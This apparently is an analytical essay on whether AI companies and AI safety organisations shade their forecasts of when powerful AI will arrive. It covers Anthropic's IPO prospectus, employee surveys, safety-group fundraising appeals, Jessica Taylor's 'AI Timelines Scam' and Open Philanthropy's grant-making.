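The statements differ mainly in precision. The middle column contains numbers that could turn out to be wrong, and the prospectus replaces them with wording that would be true across a wide range of outcomes. Nolan, who reports both the quoted risk factors and Amodei's estimate, adds that Anthropic acknowledges the concern about existential risk even "within our organization".

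Readers disagreed about whether the prospectus exaggerates or plays down the danger. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot", with only brief mentions of existential risk, and had tried to sound like a normal company. Both views are reasonable, because Mills compared the prospectus with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argued that the filing neglects the risks to everyone other than investors and that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus about those risks.

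The prospectus does contain one very ambitious plan. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Mowshowitz mentions no date for the plan, so in practice it is as impossible to score as the Dartmouth conjecture.

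Anthropic's contracts may show what it expects better than its written statements do. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in commitments for computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years. In the first half of 2026, computing cost 48% of revenue. At that share, $530 billion of computing would imply about $1.1 trillion of revenue, or $110 billion to $138 billion a year, which is 1.6 to 2 times the yearly rate of the third quarter. Mills puts the commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion, which would raise the multiple to between 2.3 and 3.

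This forecast carries a financial penalty if it is too high, because some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. It is also rather modest for a company whose revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year, and it doesn't depend on AI surpassing Nobel Prize winners by 2027. Amodei explained the difference in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic would go bankrupt if he bought enough computers for the revenue he thought possible and that revenue came a year late. He also put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at about 90%, and said his hunch was roughly fifty-fifty that it would arrive in one to three years. He appears to consider the short timeline a serious possibility while the company plans for a longer one. The contracts probably reflect the cautious end of what Anthropic expects, and the 2025 forecast the optimistic end.

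Anthropic's shareholders will have little direct power over managers whose forecasts fail. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic is also legally bound to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. Investors can sell their shares or sue, but they can't cut off funding the way a research agency can by declining to renew a grant.

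Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the safe harbour covers many of its future forecasts. If legal risk kept dates out of the prospectus, they should begin to appear in its annual reports and calls with investors. If they don't, doubt within the company becomes a more likely explanation. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and that OpenAI is likely to follow in 2027, so there will soon be other cases to compare.

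### What the staff believe

Surveys of employees could show whether AI companies publicly predict advances sooner than their own staff expect them. Anthropic published one such survey, *The AI expectations gap*, in October 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

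The result makes it unlikely that Anthropic's leaders are promoting a future that their staff do not believe in. But the survey asked about 2030, and the company had publicly forecast powerful AI for early 2027. An employee who expected it in 2029 would have answered yes while disagreeing with the company by two years. A question about 2027 would have been a much better test.

The reason for the staff's confidence is also unclear. They have seen unreleased models and experimental results, so they may know more than the public. Their agreement with the public about current abilities is slight evidence against this, because people who knew more about the next generation of AI would probably also see the present one differently. But the staff could agree with the public about current abilities and still know more about how fast AI is improving.

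Self-selection could produce the whole gap. If 39% of American adults expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, more than 100 million people hold that view, and Anthropic could fill every job from among them without changing anyone's mind or sharing inside information.

The third possible explanation is money. Many employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and the survey came out ten days before the prospectus. An anonymous answer doesn't raise the share price, so employees are unlikely to have exaggerated deliberately, but owning shares could still influence what they believe. Surveying the same people before and after they join would help to separate these explanations, as it would for researchers in general. Anthropic could also survey former employees who have sold their shares.

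Track records provide some evidence in the meantime. Insiders correctly predicted that progress would be fast, while most independent forecasters did not. Amodei's prediction about code and Musk's about human-level AI suggest that insiders also tend to expect particular results too soon. Both errors would be expected from people who follow the technology closely and think less about how slowly others adopt it.

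### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think companies also use their warnings to sell. An investor who hears that a product might end the world may conclude that it is powerful and will make a lot of money. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology. MIT Technology Review made a related charge when the prospectus appeared. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), the magazine called Anthropic's messaging a master class in "narrative capture". It mentioned Clark's speech and one at the Vatican, in which another founder, Chris Olah, described evidence of internal states in Claude that functionally mirror joy and fear.

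Another accusation is that the warnings are meant to bring in rules that hurt competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53. But after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

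The companies' best reply is that their leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while at Google, five years before Anthropic was founded. Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2014. These statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere. They are weaker evidence about timelines, because none of them gave a date, and a person who has sincerely feared AI for ten years can still be tempted to say that it is two years away.

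A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement. In Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, the company calls its strategy "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. An investor who accepts this argument has more reason to fund Anthropic if the danger is greater, and the argument becomes more urgent as the expected arrival of powerful AI gets closer.

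The prospectus is a partial test of whether Anthropic thought that danger attracted investors. If it did, it should have emphasised the danger when it was selling $92 billion of shares. It also had a legal reason to be thorough, since a risk that a company has disclosed is harder to sue over. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic still played the danger down, it probably expected frightening passages to put investors off. The length of the risk factors does not contradict him, because lawyers would ask for most of them whatever the founders believed about AI. The test covers only buyers of these shares, and early private investors, talented researchers and government officials may respond to danger differently.

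Anthropic can also point to the harm its position on safety has done to its business. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that the company now warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. A company that wanted only the publicity from appearing cautious would have had little reason to refuse such a customer. But the dispute was about limits on use, and a company can lose business over those without facing any consequences for a forecast that turns out to be two years early.

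## How AI safety organisations raise money

Most AI safety organisations have little to sell, so they depend on donors. They ask people to pay for preventing a disaster, and their case is stronger if the danger is near, a solution is possible and the organisation asking can help find it.

A nearer danger also leaves less time to find a solution. Suppose a donor gives only if the danger seems urgent and the group seems able to finish its work in time. In these invented figures, the two judgements are independent.

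| Stated arrival of dangerous AI | Donor finds it urgent | Donor thinks the work can finish in time | Donor gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| In 10 years | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| In 40 years | 15% | 90% | 14% |

This group does best by naming the middle date. A group whose research needs decades would gain from a later date, and a group campaigning for a law that could pass within two years would gain from an earlier one. The need for money therefore doesn't push every safety group towards the shortest timeline. But no similar trade-off limits how much a group exaggerates its own usefulness.

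### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published "The AI Timelines Scam", an essay about how money distorts forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. She described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help others build it sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

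Taylor began by arguing that people seeking funds have a reason to name early dates for AGI, because optimistic founders raise more money and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is possible soon. She gave the Human Brain Project as an example. Fear of rivals adds to the pressure, as it did when American researchers warned about Japan's Fifth Generation project. Taylor had heard a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, that "we" must build AGI first because others will soon build it carelessly.

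Critics could correct this optimism, but Taylor thought the field discouraged them. AI researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after his sceptical 1965 paper. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised current methods in 2018, researchers asked him for his own solutions or told him to publish at conferences rather than in magazines. If critics must propose a better way to build AGI, each criticism also gives people a new reason to expect AGI soon. Taylor concluded that "people are being duped into believing a lie". She blamed self-deception more than conscious lying, and said she wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

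The blogger Scott Alexander replied that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they offer advice about it.

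Others thought AI professors had the opposite incentive, to predict long timelines. Leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were then telling the public that AGI was far away. People who remembered the AI winters feared that hype would end in another loss of funding, so long timelines sounded more respectable. A researcher could also get most of the benefits of hype by saying that AGI was remote but narrower applications would change the world. Marcus was also a doubtful example, since some of his critics objected that he was claiming credit for doubts everyone shared, which does not amount to defending short timelines.

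One commenter pointed out that people can plan for an early date without expecting it. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so each extra piece of work matters more. A safety group that gives early AGI a one in five chance may sensibly spend most of its effort on that case. Outsiders who see only the group's plans will then think it expects AGI sooner than it does.

Taylor's claim about incentives is still plausible, but her claim that short timelines were a lie now looks much weaker. She saw little merit in the technical arguments for early AGI, but AI's later progress, especially in mathematics, has strengthened them. The secretive organisation's 20-year forecast runs until 2039. Taylor was also alarmed that 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, by 2029. Neither forecast is due yet, but both look far more reasonable than they did in 2019.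 Six years later, one commenter wrote that AI's boosters had been "directionally correct", whatever their incentives.

An incentive to make a claim weakens the claim as evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. Suppose also that a group that needs money has a 90% chance of predicting AGI by 2035 if it will arrive by then, and an 80% chance if it won't. After hearing the prediction, the reader should raise the estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%. The prediction is weak evidence because the group would probably have made it either way, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 30%.

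### What donors read

Recent appeals contain fewer dates for AGI than one would expect from Taylor's argument. MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, appealed for money the same month. The AI Futures Project (2025) had asked for money in spring 2025, after publishing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

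| Appeal | Amount sought | Arrival of powerful AI | Planned work | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6 million | No date, but the next few years may be especially important | More communications staff and detailed policy proposals in 2026 | $3.4 million, then $12.9 million from two donors |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $3 million | "Probably reasonably soon" | Keeping its website and venue open through 2026 | $1.46 million on one donation site |
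| AI Futures Project | $1.9 million to $4.7 million | Not confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after | Exercises for officials, a policy playbook and articles by the end of 2026 | About $4.5 million by September 2025 |

The firmest deadlines in such appeals concern the groups' own finances, and none of the sums in the following examples depends on when AGI arrives. Lightcone expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million, and its page on a donation site, Lightcone Infrastructure, shows a total only slightly higher. In *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million for research on subjects such as AI-enabled coups, and told donors that its basic budget would last until mid-December 2026. MIRI based its target on its reserves and expected spending. It had $10 million but wanted $16 million, enough for two years at about $8 million a year.

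Advocacy groups can also make their case without giving a date. The AI Policy Institute, with a basic budget of $3.87 million for 2026, cites polls in which most Democrats and most Republicans support AI safety rules. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop development of the most advanced AI, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong proposal.

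MIRI's researchers did expect AGI soon. Most of them answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was nine years away, or about 2032 (MIRI's 2024 strategy update). The forecast in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 was 2047 for machines that could do every task. The 15-year gap is hard to interpret because MIRI used a definition that is easier to meet, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join MIRI.

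AI safety organisations mostly promise activities, such as hiring people or writing reports, so a group that gets the money can usually keep its promises. The AI Futures Project was unusual in giving probabilities. It gave a 50% to 75% chance that exercises for officials would be a priority in the second half of 2025, and the same chance for a policy playbook built around a scenario in which the government responds wisely to AGI. That scenario seems to have become *AI 2040*, which the group published in 2026. The group gave only a 25% to 50% chance that improving its forecasts would be a priority, but it published a new forecasting model around the end of 2025. These odds concern the group's own choices, so they are little evidence of its skill at predicting results, though donors could see from them how little it had committed to.

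Groups may exaggerate more often when they describe their own importance. Lightcone estimates that it deserves about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, for which it built the website, and 7% of the credit for the impact of MIRI's best-selling book. Lightcone may have made these estimates honestly, but donors cannot check them.

### The value of a date in the title

*AI 2027* is the best example of a safety group benefiting from an early date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. By the time it appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for the first AI that could outdo human programmers was 2030. The authors stated on the website that the scenario was not a confident prediction, but many more people must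 have seen the title than this caveat.

The scenario received more than nine million views in 2025. Lightcone calculates that ten million page views would have cost about $20 million in advertising, and cites the scenario's reach as a reason to donate to Lightcone. The scenario might have attracted less attention if its title had named a later year, such as 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the title differently, saying that he had wanted to call the scenario "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 essay about 2026, and that colleagues persuaded him to shorten it. Donors did not need to believe the date either. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who gave a small sum, wrote that the scenario was substantially faster than he expected but "scarily plausible". Lightcone told its own donors that the timelines in *AI 2027* were "too short", although agreeing with them would have made its appeal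 sound more urgent.

The AI Futures Project also moved its dates, first later and then earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could fully replace a leading company's programmers had moved to late 2029. In spring 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was asked about a much harder milestone and gave a median of 2050, so the real disagreement is smaller than the gap of about 22 years.

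In mid-2026 the project graded its own scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lists clear misses, such as a predicted Chinese government effort to combine the country's AI projects. The project was grading itself and chose which measures to include, but a group trying to protect an early date would have had little reason to publish a result below 100%.

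On its donation page, the AI Futures Project now says that AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might arrive "within just a few years". Because of the word "might", this forecast cannot be scored as right or wrong.

### Telling donors that the plan will probably fail

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI was moving to policy work, which also seemed "very unlikely to save us", because every other plan it knew of looked worse. If safety groups simply told donors what would bring in money, they would present the problem as solvable.

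In December 2024, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended research on the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024), a warning that could have helped it raise money from frightened supporters. It had planned a fundraiser for that year but did not hold one after finding that it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

Pessimism can still help a group raise money. If research can't succeed in time, the obvious alternative is to halt AI development, and MIRI campaigns for a halt. One reader of the strategy update warned that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research made visible progress. Others replied that people should trust MIRI less if it proved wrong. MIRI therefore risks losing credibility if it overstates its case, though it could call any apparent progress superficial.

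Small donors gave only a small share of the money MIRI raised during and after its 2025 fundraiser. About 350 people gave $1.8 million in the fundraiser, and a matching grant added $1.6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, gave $10 million. These two supplied nearly four-fifths of the total. Such large donors can question staff in private, so the public appeal may reveal little about what persuaded them.

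### Promises about research

Safety researchers seldom promise a result by a date. OpenAI did so in July 2023, when it formed a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

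The announcement was meant to recruit researchers rather than donors, but it resembled a funding document because the team needed OpenAI to keep supplying computers. OpenAI wrote that it could not guarantee success, so its four-year deadline was a target rather than a forecast. It also thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, which suggests it chose four years because a solution might be needed by then. The Dartmouth project's two months were not based on an estimate of the work either.

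Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after creating it. The team had published some research, including a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received its promised share of computing power.

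| Promise | Due | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will aim to solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Not yet due, but the team no longer exists |
| OpenAI will give the work 20% of its secured computing power | July 2027 | Not met for the original team |
| MIRI's research programme of 2017 will produce a promising approach to alignment | No date | Impossible to score, but MIRI judged that it had largely failed |

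OpenAI kept some alignment researchers on other teams, so it could still reach the first goal. Its broken pledge of resources is clearer evidence, because OpenAI controlled those resources and could have provided them without a scientific breakthrough.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. MIRI had kept much of the research private, so outsiders could hardly have judged this before he did. The admission did not ruin MIRI's finances, since large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let it go without a fundraiser until 2025. But donors linked to cryptocurrency gave heavily in boom years, so these gifts are only weak evidence that donors reward candour.

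Fundraising material can also keep promising work that is no longer an organisation's focus. MIRI's page on a donation site, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, describes the organisation as doing "foundational mathematical research", although its main work is now warning the public and policymakers. The same page notes that the AI field has a reputation for overselling its progress.

Lightcone tells donors that independent evaluation is rare in AI safety, although funders could check what became of their old grants. When Lightcone tried to evaluate projects itself, it counted how often survey respondents mentioned each one, then divided by the project's estimated cost. It got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself, 6.4 for the career advice group 80,000 Hours and 5 for university groups. Lightcone admitted that the method was strange. It measures influence rather than successful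 research, and a small error in the estimated costs would change the order.

Grants for early-stage projects are even harder to judge. EA Funds says its Long-Term Future Fund, which it is closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. It expects most grants from the successor fund to achieve little or nothing, and a few large successes to make up for the rest. A list of failed projects would therefore not refute its strategy. A fair evaluation would have to cover every grant and consider whether the most successful projects would have happened without the funding.

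### Did Open Philanthropy's long timelines control its grants?

Taylor thought that money led people to forecast too early a date for AGI. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made nearly the opposite charge against Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. He believed that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the foundation expected AGI to be at least 30 years away and put the chance of utter ruin from AI below 10%. He also believed that the foundation decided its grants according to these views, and he recalled its staff telling him that MIRI should address the views if it wanted money. He asked insiders to correct him.

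His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. The smallest was the computing a human brain does while growing up, and the largest was all the computing brains did during evolution. Her central estimates ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ calculations. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computing, assuming that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. Her overall median was the year 2050.

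Cotra's result depended heavily on her assumptions. Kokotajlo put figures he thought more accurate into her spreadsheet and got a median date of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

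Several replies accepted Yudkowsky's description of the foundation's beliefs but denied that those beliefs determined its grants. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022, had written in 2021 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He thought a 10% chance was enough to justify urgent action. His team had spent considerable time asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could make more difference in those scenarios.

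A researcher whose group had received money from Open Philanthropy recalled asking one of the foundation's employees for an opinion. The employee refused to give one because the foundation did not want grant recipients to copy its beliefs. This is good evidence that some staff saw the danger of such copying and tried to prevent it, though applicants could still read the foundation's views in its published reports.

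Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week while someone else is calling people to the lifeboats. He also suspected that forecasters could sense what the foundation wanted to hear and had given it reassuringly slow forecasts. But Cotra's report had predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run in 2024 to cost only $35 million. Forecasters trying to please the foundation would have given a much higher figure. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might have been worse at predicting AI than he had thought.

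Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, whose report had put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, both later revised their estimates towards earlier AI or greater danger. A reader of Alexander's blog noted in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* that they did so before ChatGPT, but still found it a little suspicious that both had moved in the same direction as opinion around them.

A commenter recalled attending a private event in 2018 where people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others to build AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the account is accurate, some people stated later dates than they believed, for reasons of safety rather than money. The account is anonymous and seven years old, but it describes a motive missing from Taylor's argument.

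Yudkowsky was probably right about what the foundation believed, but the replies suggest those beliefs probably didn't decide most research grants. The beliefs may have mattered more for public campaigning, since a funder that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has less reason to pay someone to tell the public it is nearly certain. Most of the people who commented had a stake in the answer. Several had worked for the foundation or received its money, and Yudkowsky's own organisation had wanted more of it. A better test would be to compare applications that the same group sent to funders that disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

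### Donors who own shares in AI companies

If applicants do adapt to their funders' beliefs, the next donors may push them towards earlier dates. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees want to give too, though they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but 1% of the founders' pledge would be 32 times what the Long-Term Future Fund has granted since 2017.

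The money is far from certain. The founders' pledges are voluntary and can be revoked, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), and their value depends on the share price. Anthropic will match some employees' gifts by up to three to one, so a fall in the share price could reduce both the gifts and the matching money.

Applicants already cite the money they expect later as a reason to give now. EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and is asking for much more, partly because new organisations need time to grow before the larger gifts arrive. It cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving, and an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately. The appeal's deadline is based on when the money will arrive rather than when AGI will, and anyone will be able to check whether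 the money came.

Anthropic's survey suggests that most of its staff expect rapid progress in AI. Staff who donate may therefore think an applicant who expects slow progress is badly informed. When applying to Open Philanthropy, it may once have been safer to predict that advanced AI would arrive later, so the same applicant could face opposite pressures from the two funders.

Share ownership could also affect what applicants propose. Stopping the development of advanced AI would probably make Anthropic's shares less valuable, so a group asking shareholders for money may hesitate to call for a halt. The evidence so far is mixed. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and still gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants a halt. But most of his fortune came from Facebook, so he had less to lose than an employee whose savings are all in Anthropic shares.

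A large increase in funding could also reduce the pressure to exaggerate. EA Funds expects good organisations to become scarcer than money. In the model of strategic misstatement, applicants shorten their timelines only if a later date lowers their chance of a grant. That chance would depend less on the date if donors were competing to fund a few capable groups. Researchers could compare appeals written before spring 2027, when employees will be able to give away most of their shares, with the same groups' later appeals to see which effect is stronger.
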